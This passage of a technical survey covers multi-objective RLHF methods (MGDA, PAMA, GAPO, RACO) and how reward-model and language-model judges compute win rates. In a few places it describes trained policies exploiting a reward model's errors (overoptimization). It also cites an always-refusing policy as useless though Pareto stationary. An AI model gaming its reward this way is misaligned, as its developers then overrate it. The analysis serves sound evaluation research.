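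Some developers accept the loss. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that Qwen3 became worse at hard mathematics and programming problems in its reasoning mode after training on a broad range of general tasks. The team suspected that the broader training had caused the decline, but kept the model because it was more versatile.

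## Can training find updates that improve every objective?

Changing the weights on rewards determines which objective gets worse so that others can improve. Another family of methods looks for updates that make no objective worse. Like the gradient-based version of dynamic reward weighting, they compute a separate gradient for each objective, but they combine the gradients so that every objective improves. The idea comes from the mathematics of multi-objective optimisation, and machine-learning researchers later applied it to multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks together.

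### When two gradients conflict

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its two objectives have gradients $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$. A small step in direction $d$ changes objective $i$ by roughly $g_i \cdot d$ times the step size. The gradients conflict because their dot product is negative (−2), so following either one alone harms the other objective.

The average of the two gradients is (1.75, 0.5). Moving in that direction raises the first objective by 7 and lowers the second by 0.375. Although the gradients are weighted equally, the first is 3.6 times as long as the second, so it dominates the average.

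The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed in 2009, chooses the weights that make the weighted average as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2 \quad \text{with } \alpha_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

In the example, the weights are 0.153 and 0.847, and the shortest weighted average of the gradients is about (0.188, 0.847). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.753, so both objectives improve equally to first order. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, prove that all objectives whose weights lie strictly between 0 and 1 improve equally in this sense.

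"Equally" means by the same amount in each reward's units. If the second reward were multiplied by ten, MGDA would again give both objectives the same gain, but in the old units the second would gain only a tenth as much as the first. The guarantee also assumes exact gradients and a tiny step, whereas real training estimates the gradients from a few sampled responses and takes larger steps.

Gradient conflict may not be the main cause of interference. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between the objectives' gradients while training three models. The gradients mostly did not conflict, and they moved closer to right angles as training went on. When no gradients conflict, a small step along an ordinary weighted sum does not harm any objective, so there is little for MGDA to fix. Sampling noise could be hiding some conflict, but the measurements show no sign of the persistent conflict that MGDA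 was designed to handle.

### Where MGDA stops

A policy is at a Pareto stationary point if no direction improves every objective to first order. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero. MGDA stops there because its update is the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which is zero.

Stopping at a Pareto stationary policy does not guarantee a desirable balance. For example, suppose a policy refuses every request and has the highest possible harmlessness score. Its harmlessness gradient is zero, so a weighted average of the gradients that puts all the weight on harmlessness is also zero, and the policy is Pareto stationary even though it is useless. Policies A, B and C in the first section's table could all be stationary too, and the definition does not rank them. A stationary policy can even be worse on every objective than a distant policy that small steps would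 never reach.

Problems start before an objective is fully optimized. Li and colleagues point out that when gradients differ greatly in length, MGDA favours the shortest, which may belong to an objective with little left to gain. In the example, shrinking $g_2$ to a tenth of its length would raise its weight from 85% to 99%. The first objective's gain would fall from 0.753 to about 0.01, even though its own gradient had not changed.

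### PAMA's shortcut

MGDA needs the full gradient of every objective. PAMA, which He and Maghsudi tested on long film reviews and long, harmless answers, replaces those gradients with advantages.

It first sets every negative advantage to zero, which He and Maghsudi say makes training more stable. A response that scores worse than expected then has no effect, whereas ordinary PPO would make it less likely.

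PAMA then uses the fact that, for a given response, the objectives' gradients differ only in their advantages. The rest of each gradient describes how the parameters affect the response's probability, and that part is the same for all of them. So the length of the combined gradient cannot exceed the combined advantage times a common factor. PAMA minimises the combined advantage:

$$\min_{c}\; \Big(\sum_i c_i A_i\Big)^2 \quad \text{with } c_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i c_i = 1$$

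A weighted average of the advantages can take any value between the smallest and the largest, so the solution is the value in that range closest to zero. If the advantages are all positive or all negative, the solution is the advantage closest to zero, and otherwise it is zero.

The all-negative case never arises, because PAMA has already removed the negative advantages. If $A'_i$ is the advantage before that removal, the combined advantage becomes

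$$s^* = \min_i \max(A'_i,\, 0)$$

The update therefore uses the smallest advantage, so a response contributes nothing to the update if its advantage on any objective is zero. The four responses below are invented examples.

| Response | Helpfulness advantage | Harmlessness advantage | Equal-weight average | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.75 | +0.3 |
| 2 | +2.0 | −0.1 | +0.95 | 0 |
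| 3 | +1.5 | 0 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.90 | 0 |

PAMA learns only from responses that score better than expected on every objective. GD²PO also discards responses with mixed results, but it keeps those that score worse than expected on every objective, so the policy learns what to avoid. PAMA has a particular problem with objectives the policy has already mastered. Once every response earns the reward for an objective, none scores better than expected on it, and the resulting zero advantage cancels the signal from objectives that still need to improve.

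This consequence is an inference from the formula, and the paper doesn't discuss it. The pseudocode is compatible with it but leaves some room for doubt. It computes the clipped advantages, applies the closed-form solution and then updates the policy, but it doesn't specify whether the problem is solved for each token, each response or the whole batch. If the solution uses batch averages, one response could not cancel its own signal. But all the weight would still go to the objective with the smallest average advantage, so a mastered objective would remain a problem.

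He and Maghsudi also prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point. If the inference is right, this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the update can vanish just because no sampled response does better than expected on every objective.

For $n$ objectives and $d$ parameters, finding MGDA's weights takes on the order of $n^2d$ operations, because the algorithm needs the dot product of every pair of gradients. PAMA is claimed to need only on the order of $n$. With 10 objectives and 10 billion parameters, that would be about $10^{12}$ operations for MGDA and 10 for PAMA.

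But this comparison covers only the step that finds the weights. PAMA still has to generate responses, score them and update the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model of that size uses $10^{12}$ operations on just 17 tokens. PAMA's main advantage is that it doesn't compute and store a separate gradient for each objective. Ten such gradients would take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number. This advantage was smaller in the experiment with LLaMA-2, because He and Maghsudi trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA).

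### PAMA and MGDA in a later test

He and Maghsudi report that PAMA consistently beat MGDA-UB, but their version of MGDA-UB also works on advantages instead of full gradients. It differs from PAMA mainly in keeping negative advantages, so the comparison gives little evidence of how PAMA would perform against MGDA itself.

Lu and Jiang later tested PAMA and MGDA with full gradients on MATH-500, using 0-or-1 rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. PAMA failed to learn the task on two base models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. The Qwen3 result is especially informative because eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives together on that model.

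MGDA was one of those eight, and it did better there than the weighted sum, whose accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak. On the Qwen2.5 base model, MGDA did worse, falling 0.42 from its peak, the largest loss of any method, while the weighted sum fell 0.14. Updates that improve every objective should not produce such a fall, so the guarantee evidently did not hold in real training. One possible reason is that MGDA shifted its weight to clarity and conciseness as the policy's performance on them improved and their gradients shrank.

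The inference about zero advantages would explain part of PAMA's failure. If a response has to beat expectations on all three rewards, only correct answers can provide a signal, and the Qwen2.5 base model began with an accuracy of 0.02, or about one correct response in fifty. But rare successes can't be the whole explanation, because PAMA also hardly changed the behaviour of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, which began at 0.48.

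These are the same instruction-tuned model's averages over three seeds on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. "Helpfulness" is the reward for up to 150 words.

| Method | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 |

Before training, instruction following was about 0.50 and helpfulness about 0.76. MGDA raised both, whereas the weighted sum slightly lowered helpfulness. Most developers would still prefer the weighted sum's policy, which follows far more instructions but writes shorter responses. PAMA's policy wrote responses of the maximum length and followed instructions much less well than the original model. Cancelled signals can explain why a policy barely changes, but not why PAMA's became so much worse.

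The two papers' tests differ in many ways that could matter. He and Maghsudi used GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models, with rewards that vary by degrees and only two objectives. A response can easily beat expectations on both, though fewer would beat them on all of three. Their version of PAMA also runs on PPO, with a learned prediction of each reward, while Lu and Jiang used REINFORCE for their main runs and repeated the mathematics runs with GRPO. PAMA failed on the Qwen2.5 base model with both algorithms. Lu and Jiang say they followed the original implementation of PAMA, but they were also promoting their own method. Until somebody runs PAMA with PPO on a recent model, its early success is weak evidence that it would help such models.

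### GAPO gives larger gradients more progress

GAPO, the method that Li and colleagues propose, tries to correct MGDA's preference for short gradients. It rescales each gradient before looking for the shortest average:

$$\tilde g_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2$$

With $p = 1$, every rescaled gradient has length 1. With $p = 2$, long gradients become short and short ones become long. Because MGDA favours short gradients, it then favours the objectives whose original gradients were long. In both cases, each objective's first-order gain is proportional to $\|g_i\|^p$. In the running example, both objectives still improve, but the first gains 3.6 times as much as the second with $p = 1$ and 12.8 times as much with $p = 2$. Choosing $p = 1$ also removes the dependence on units, since multiplying a reward by ten no longer changes its rescaled gradient.

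A second version, P-GAPO, lets the user set weights $\lambda_i$. It gives each gradient a length of 1 and adds them up:

$$d = \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}$$

For two objectives with equal weights, P-GAPO moves in the same direction as GAPO with $p = 1$, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length is their midpoint. With unequal weights, P-GAPO is no longer guaranteed to improve both objectives. In the example, the second objective falls once the first has more than 69% of the weight. A user who chose such weights would presumably want their preference to take priority over improving both objectives.

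Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO and two 7-billion-parameter reward models from the Safe RLHF project, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The table gives average scores from those same reward models on about 8,200 test prompts.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
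| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both objectives, although the gain in helpfulness is small. MGDA still did well here, perhaps because learned scores have no maximum for a policy to reach, so neither gradient vanished. Safe RLHF's poor harmlessness score is weaker evidence against the method than it appears, because the method only requires harmlessness to stay above a limit. The starting model already met that limit on average, so training put little pressure on the score to rise.

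On prompts from Anthropic's dataset, which played no part in this training, GAPO with $p = 1$ scored 12.56 for helpfulness and 9.82 for harmlessness, while MGDA scored 10.90 and 8.22. The reward models that guided the training produced these scores, so they may partly reflect responses that exploit the models' errors. GPT-4o separately compared each policy's responses with the starting model's on 129 helpfulness prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harm. It also rated GAPO with $p = 1$ highly, and well above $p = 2$.

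P-GAPO gave better trade-offs than a plain weighted sum in most cases when helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, but the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Separate gradients seem to help most when a developer wants a fairly even balance between objectives.

Storing a full gradient for each objective takes too much memory, so Li and colleagues used only the gradients of the model's last layer. This weakens GAPO's guarantee, because a combination of gradients that improves both objectives for that layer may not improve both once the other layers are updated too.

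### RACO corrects a weighted update

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply a related idea directly to preference pairs. Their method, RACO, builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. Each objective has its own preferred response $y_i^+$ and rejected response $y_i^-$, and its own loss:

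$$L_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The loss falls as the policy shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. If annotators find response A more helpful and response B safer, the two losses have exactly opposite gradients on that pair, so no update can improve both. RACO can therefore find a common improvement only across a batch of pairs.

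At each step, it does the following:

1. It adds up the objectives' gradients with the user's weights $w_i$, which gives $g_0$.
2. It looks for a mixture of the gradients, with weights $p_i$, that favours the objectives $g_0$ serves badly.
3. It lowers any $p_i$ that exceeds the user's weight $w_i$, which gives the clipped mixture $\tilde G$.
4. It updates the policy along $g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\tilde G/\|\tilde G\|$, where $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction.

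The third step, clipping, is RACO's addition to an older method called CAGrad. Chen and colleagues argue that without it the correction can move too far towards an objective that the user considers unimportant. Suppose the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction's weights are 0.3 and 0.7. Clipping changes the correction's weights to 0.3 and 0.2, so the second objective's share of the correction drops from 70% to 40%. But if one objective has all the weight in the correction, clipping has no effect on the result, because the fourth step restores the mixture to full length.

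That happens in the running example. With equal weights, RACO bases the whole correction on the second objective. That objective improves if $c$ is above about 0.18 and gets worse if $c$ is smaller. The next table compares the methods' first-order gains for steps of the same length.

| Method | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | +3.85 | −0.21 |
| MGDA | +0.87 | +0.87 |
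| GAPO, $p = 1$ | +2.10 | +0.59 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | +3.10 | +0.24 |
| RACO, equal weights, $c = 0.5$ | +2.86 | +0.34 |

All except the plain average improve both objectives, but they divide the gains very differently, so choosing among them is another way of choosing a balance between the objectives.

Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is both Pareto stationary and a stationary point of the user's weighted loss. The second property matters more because it ties the result to the user's weights, which MGDA ignores. It also means that RACO can converge only to points that plain training on the weighted loss could also converge to. RACO's correction changes the path training takes and may lead to a better one of those points. The proof does not account for sampling noise.

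Chen and colleagues tested RACO on summarisation and safety alignment with models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They report that it achieved consistently better trade-offs than existing methods that also don't use a reward model.

### What separate gradients cost

Each update with an ordinary weighted sum needs one backward pass, the computation that works out how each parameter should change. PAMA and COVER also need just one, because they set the weights using only rewards or advantages. MGDA, RACO and the gradient-based version of dynamic reward weighting need one backward pass per objective.

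A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an update with one shared forward pass and a backward pass for each of three objectives takes about 2.3 times as much computation as usual. In reinforcement learning, the whole training run slows down by less than that, because generating responses often takes much of the time and takes no longer with more objectives. RACO learns from existing pairs and generates no responses, so extra backward passes make up a larger share of its computation. Memory may be the tighter limit, since each full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

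Lu and Jiang classify GAPO as needing a backward pass per objective. Because GAPO uses only last-layer gradients to weight the objectives, an efficient implementation could stop each pass after one layer and then run a single full pass on the combined loss.

The extra computation did not reliably improve results in Lu and Jiang's tests. On the Qwen2.5 base model, the two methods with the highest final accuracy, about 0.44, used only rewards. These were the Lagrange multiplier method and smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which gives more weight to objectives far below their best score so far. Models trained with either method kept their accuracy partly by writing responses three to four times as long as COVER's.

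## How is a win rate calculated when a reward model is the judge?

Average rewards describe one policy at a time. To compare two policies, researchers often report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one policy's response to the other's. The judge can be a person, a reward model or a language model. The calculation is simplest with a reward model because it gives every response a numerical score.

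### From scores to a percentage

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ prompts, preferably ones that neither model saw in training.
2. Generate one response to each prompt from each model.
3. Score both responses with the reward model.
4. Count a win wherever the first model's response scores higher, and treat ties by a stated rule.

If model A answers prompt $x_i$ with $a_i$ and model B answers it with $b_i$, A's win rate over B is

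$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[r(x_i,a_i) > r(x_i,b_i)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[r(x_i,a_i) = r(x_i,b_i)]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use this definition, in which a tie counts as half a win. Two identical models then have an expected win rate of 50%.

Suppose A wins on 600 of 1,000 prompts and loses on the other 400. The usual 95% interval is

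$$0.6 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} = 0.6 \pm 0.030$$

or 57.0% to 63.0%. With 60 wins in 100 prompts, it would run from 50.4% to 69.6%. The interval covers only the luck involved in drawing prompts and responses. Retraining the model with another random seed, or changing the judge, could move the result outside it.

Small advantages take many prompts to detect. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model with a true win rate of 55% needs 617 comparisons without ties to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant lead, while a model with a true win rate of 60% needs 153.

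Learned scores rarely tie exactly, but rule-based rewards and language-model judges often produce ties, and the win rate then depends heavily on how they are counted. Here is an invented result of 300 wins, 500 ties and 200 losses under four rules for counting ties.

| Treatment of ties | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Half a win | 55% |
| Not a win | 30% |
| A win | 80% |
| Left out | 60% |

Papers differ in how they count ties. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (2025) divides wins by all samples, so a tie lowers the win rate as much as a loss does. *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn* (2025) reports combined win and tie rates. A model that scores 30% under the first convention may therefore be better than one that scores 60% under the second.

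### The baseline and the order of the responses

The natural baseline is the policy before RLHF. A win rate of 50% against it means that the judge prefers neither policy overall. But two methods' win rates against this baseline don't determine which method would win head to head. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared a policy trained on human preferences with one trained on a language model's preferences. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the first to the starting policy 73% of the time and the second 71% of the time. In direct comparisons between the two, each won half the time.

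Both trained policies also wrote longer summaries than the starting policy, averaging 161 and 164 characters compared with 132. The researchers fitted a model that predicted wins from the ratio of the lengths, then used it to estimate win rates of 61% and 59% for summaries of equal length.

Head-to-head results can even form a circle. These are invented scores from one reward model for three policies.

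| Prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Policy A beats policy B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. All three policies have the same average score. No ranking of them is consistent with all three win rates, so a paper that reports only one comparison could make any of them look best.

Leaderboards with many models usually compare each with one fixed baseline to save computation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 baselines on a benchmark of 750 prompts, using language models as judges. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the set, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so using it as the baseline on those prompts did not help rank the others. A mid-ranked baseline gave more reliable rankings. The researchers recommend direct comparison when there are only two or three models, or when a natural baseline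 exists.

A standard reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses cannot affect their scores. A judge that sees both together may favour one position. Lee and colleagues showed Google's PaLM 2 models pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%, nearly always choosing the second. If the smallest model judged two equally good policies and always saw the new policy's response second, the new policy would have a win rate of about 77%. The model would choose the new policy's response because of its position in about 55% of pairs, and for its quality in half of the 44% where position did not decide the choice.

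Randomising the order of the responses prevents this bias from favouring one policy on average, but the affected verdicts still add noise. Running the judge twice, with the order swapped, takes more compute but shows which verdicts depend on the order. The evaluator can then average the two verdicts or record a draw when they disagree.

### Frequent small wins and rare large losses

A win rate ignores margins. Suppose that A's response scores 0.1 higher than B's on 90 prompts and 5 lower on 10. A has a win rate of 90%, but the average difference in reward is

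$$\frac{90 \times 0.1 - 10 \times 5}{100} = -0.41$$

A third method uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each score difference into the share of annotators expected to prefer A's response. A lead of 0.1 gives about 52.5%, and a deficit of 5 gives 0.7%. The predicted share averages about 47% over the 100 prompts. The win rate is 90% because it counts each nearly even split as a full win.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows how these measures are related. Let $p$ be the probability that people prefer A's response to B's on a given prompt. The paper proves that an evaluation that respects both people's preferences and how often each prompt and response occurs must be an average of $h(p)$ for some increasing function $h$. Choosing $h(p) = p$ gives the ordinary win rate, here 47%. Choosing $h(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ gives the average difference in reward, here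 −0.41, but only if the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's preferences correctly. Real annotators may not be as consistent as the formula requires. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, then 78% must prefer A to C.

Average reward also depends on the reward model's scale. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the average difference by ten but doesn't change the number of wins. The scale can also vary between prompts. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between a response's score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. A one-point gap may separate the best response from the worst on one prompt and two middling responses on another, so a few prompts with widely spread scores can dominate the average.

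Whether the win rate or the average is more useful depends on the losses. If A's ten bad responses contain dangerous instructions, a 90% win rate is a poor reason to release it. If the reward model exaggerates the differences on those ten prompts, the average is misleading. Reporting both measures and reading the responses with the largest losses usually shows which is the case.

### Three kinds of judge

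The easiest judge to use is the reward model that trained the policy. Its scores show whether training raised that reward, but not whether the policy gained by exploiting the reward model's errors. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *West-of-N* against using it to evaluate responses.

The choice of judge can change the win rate substantially. In one experiment, a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries from the starting policy, which then competed against a single summary from the same policy. If that reward model had also been the judge, the chosen summary would have won about 64 times in 65, or 98.5%, because it would lose only when the single summary was the best of all 65. With a separately trained judge, it won 85.2% of the time.

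The second kind of judge is a separate reward model. *West-of-N* (2024) generates artificial preference pairs, and *InfAlign* (2024, conference version 2025) prepares a policy for the way people will sample from it. Both needed a judge that had not guided the training. The table gives each judge's accuracy in predicting human preferences.

| | *West-of-N* | *InfAlign* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | T5-XXL, 11 billion parameters | PaLM 2 S |
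| Judge | T5-Large | PaLM 2 M |
| Accuracy on summaries | 71.3% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on helpfulness | 64.5% | 77.7% |
| Accuracy on harmlessness | 70.0% | 77.0% |

The *West-of-N* judge is smaller than the policy and less accurate, but it was trained on human comparisons that the team had kept out of the training reward model's data. *InfAlign*'s judge is larger than the model used for both the policy and the training reward, but it was trained on the same preference datasets as the training reward model, so the two may reflect some of the same annotator biases, such as a preference for long answers. A larger judge and separate data are different safeguards, and a developer would ideally have both. The accuracies have a low practical ceiling because, as Balashankar and colleagues note, human raters often agree with each other less than 77% of the time on these tasks.

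Several reward models can also judge together by majority vote. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) uses three. If each were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time. Reward models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

The third kind of judge is a language model with written instructions. Pace and colleagues used GPT-4 as a second judge and gave it a few worked examples. Such a judge can apply a new criterion without training, but its judgments depend on the instructions. In the safety experiments with RACO, for example, the judge considered both helpfulness and harmlessness, with instructions to put harmlessness first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this priority affects the results. Reversing it could change which model wins,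 even with the same responses.

### Win rates for several objectives

With several objectives, a developer can calculate a separate win rate for each. Suppose a new policy wins on helpfulness for 80% of prompts and on harmlessness for 45%. It loses on harmlessness more often than it wins, but the average of the two win rates is 62.5%, which looks like a clear improvement. A combined score can hide a loss in the same way.

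You also can't tell from the two percentages how often a response wins on both objectives. That share is at most 45%, the policy's win rate on harmlessness. The two win rates, 80% and 45%, add up to 125%, so at least 25% of responses must win on both. The table shows these two extremes and the result if the wins are independent, assuming no ties.

| Overlap | Wins on both | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Loses on both |
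|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 25% | 55% | 20% | 0% |
| Independent | 36% | 44% | 9% | 11% |
| Largest | 45% | 35% | 0% | 20% |

If the win rate on each objective stays the same, a policy that wins on both objectives more often also loses on both more often. Without ties, the share of double wins minus the share of double losses depends only on the two separate win rates, so it is 25 points in every row. A high share of double wins is therefore hard to interpret without the share of double losses.

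A joint win rate requires judging both objectives on the same prompts. Teams that test helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on attempts to provoke bad behaviour, as Anthropic did in 2022, can report only separate results. Multiplying those results does not reliably give the joint rate. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* measures honesty by multiplying the share of truthful responses by the share of informative ones. If both shares are 80%, the product is 64%, but the share of responses that are both truthful and informative could be between 60% and 80%.

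Using one reward model to judge every objective is risky too. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of existing reward models to see which qualities those models captured. For UltraRM-13B, the classifiers were right 74.5% of the time on helpfulness but only 54.5% on harmlessness. For GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the figures were 71.1% and 90.9%. UltraRM-13B would probably be a poor judge of harmlessness even if its overall accuracy looked respectable.

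*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) likewise finds that reward models trained on both objectives do not consistently match those trained on one, which is a reason to use separate judges. However, a judge's name can be a poor guide to what it judges best. On tests designed to catch responses that only seem helpful, a reward model trained for harmlessness beat one trained for helpfulness.

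### Fronts and joint wins in MO-ODPO

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated its method, MO-ODPO, with Pareto fronts and joint wins. MO-ODPO trains a single policy that takes the desired weights for the objectives in its prompt. At each training step, the policy generates two responses, learned reward models score them, and the update favors the response with the higher weighted sum of scores. The main experiments used PaLM 2 XS for the policy and the reward models. One task paired helpfulness with harmlessness, and the other paired the quality of a summary with its factual consistency.

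To plot the fronts, the team measured each method's average rewards at 11 balances, from all the weight on one objective to all the weight on the other. MO-ODPO's front dominated every rival method's except that of a version of rewarded soups. That version reached higher scores on each single objective, but Gupta and colleagues judge its trade-offs inferior. The reward models used for these scores had also guided the training, so the team added a second evaluation with a language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, as the judge.

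Gemini compared 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with those from each other method, one criterion at a time. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped. To win a prompt, a method had to be better on one criterion and at least tie on the other, which applies the definition of dominance to single prompts. If each method was better on one criterion, neither won. Both methods can therefore have win rates well below 50%, so MO-ODPO's win rate is hard to interpret without the other method's. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than those of the other methods, with larger gains on the helpfulness and harmlessness task.

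The win rates cover much less of the trade-off than the fronts do. The team sampled responses at only two balances, 80/20 and 20/80, so the 50/50 balance that many developers would want appears only in the fronts. The team also appears to have judged each criterion on the responses generated with the weights favouring it. If so, a method could win a prompt with one response that was more helpful and another that was more harmless. The win rate would then show how well a policy follows the requested weights, but would be little evidence that any single response is better on both criteria.

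### When most responses are equally safe

In the RLAIF experiments, Lee and colleagues used win rates for summaries and helpful dialogue, where evaluators ranked the responses without ties. They did not use win rates for harmlessness, because many responses were equally safe and would have been hard to rank. Someone who has to choose between two safe replies will probably choose on style or helpfulness, so the harmlessness win rate would partly measure those qualities.

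The evaluators labelled each response on its own as harmless or harmful. The harmless rate was 64% for the starting policy, 76% after training on human preferences and 88% after training on preferences from a language model.

A win rate that allowed ties would have made these gains look smaller. If a harmless response beats a harmful one and all other pairs tie, counting ties as half gives

$$W = 0.5 + \frac{h_A - h_B}{2}$$

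where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two harmless rates. For 88% against 64%, the win rate is 62%. That sounds modest, although the share of harmful responses fell by two thirds, from 36% to 12%.

A harmless rate also needs no baseline, so a developer can set a minimum for it before release. A policy with a 90% win rate on safety could still be dangerous if the baseline were worse. The drawback of a yes-or-no label is that it gives a curt refusal the same credit as a thoughtful one. Such a label is also harder to get from an ordinary reward model than a win rate is. The model's scores have no natural zero, so someone has to use human-labeled responses to decide which scores count as harmless.

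## How far does a high win rate show that a model is better aligned?

A high win rate can mislead because the judge chooses differently from people, or because people's preferences themselves leave out something that matters.

### Random and systematic judge errors

Suppose people would prefer model A's response on 60% of prompts, and a judge agrees with people on 77% of pairs, whichever model they prefer. The judge then picks A on $0.6 \times 0.77 + 0.4 \times 0.23 = 55.4\%$ of prompts. In general, if $W$ is the win rate with people as judges and $a$ is the judge's rate of agreement with them,

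$$W_{\text{judge}} - 0.5 = (2a-1)(W - 0.5)$$

Random errors like these shrink a lead but don't reverse it if the judge does better than chance. At 77% agreement, a lead shrinks to 54% of its true size, so detecting it takes about 3.4 times as many prompts.

A judge's systematic errors can create a lead where none exists. Suppose a judge picks the longer response on a fifth of pairs regardless of quality, and judges the rest as people would. If model A always writes the longer response, its win rate becomes $0.2 + 0.8W$, where $W$ is its win rate with human judges.

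| People's win rate for A | Judge with random errors, 77% agreement | Judge that picks the longer response on a fifth of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44.6% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 55.4% | 68% |
| 70% | 60.8% | 76% |

With the second judge, a model that people prefer only 40% of the time appears to win. Testing more prompts would narrow the 95% interval, to about one point either side of the estimate with 10,000 prompts, but wouldn't correct the estimate.

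A judge's overall agreement with people doesn't show what kind of errors it makes or how its agreement varies across pairs. The *West-of-N* judge matched human choices on 71.3% of summary pairs. If its errors had been random and equally common on all pairs, no policy could have had a win rate above 71.3%, yet the best-of-64 summaries had one of 85.2%. This may be partly because the best of 64 summaries is probably easier to tell from an ordinary one than the two summaries in a typical human comparison are from each other. But the judge may also have shared some errors with the reward model that picked the summaries, and the win rate alone can't separate these explanations.

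### Why a policy's own reward model is its weakest judge

Training reinforces responses that the reward model overrates as well as good ones, so the reward model's errors come to favour the trained policy. If the same reward model also judges the comparison, it counts those errors as wins.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of this effect in a simple case. Let a response's score $s$ be its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed. The expected quality of a response with that score is

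$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z])\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error both average zero and have equal variances, a response that the first judge scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1. A second judge with equally large but independent errors would score that response 1 on average, matching its expected quality, because training has not selected for the second judge's errors.

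In this example, either judge would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, much like the judges in *West-of-N* and *InfAlign*. Suppose the first judge is used to pick the best of 64 responses, and that response is compared with a single response from the same policy. The chosen response would have a win rate of 98.5% according to the first judge, but it would truly be better only about 90% of the time. Its win rate according to the second judge would be about 81%, because that judge's random errors shrink the measured lead. Understating the improvement in this way is usually safer than overstating it.

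### Overoptimization

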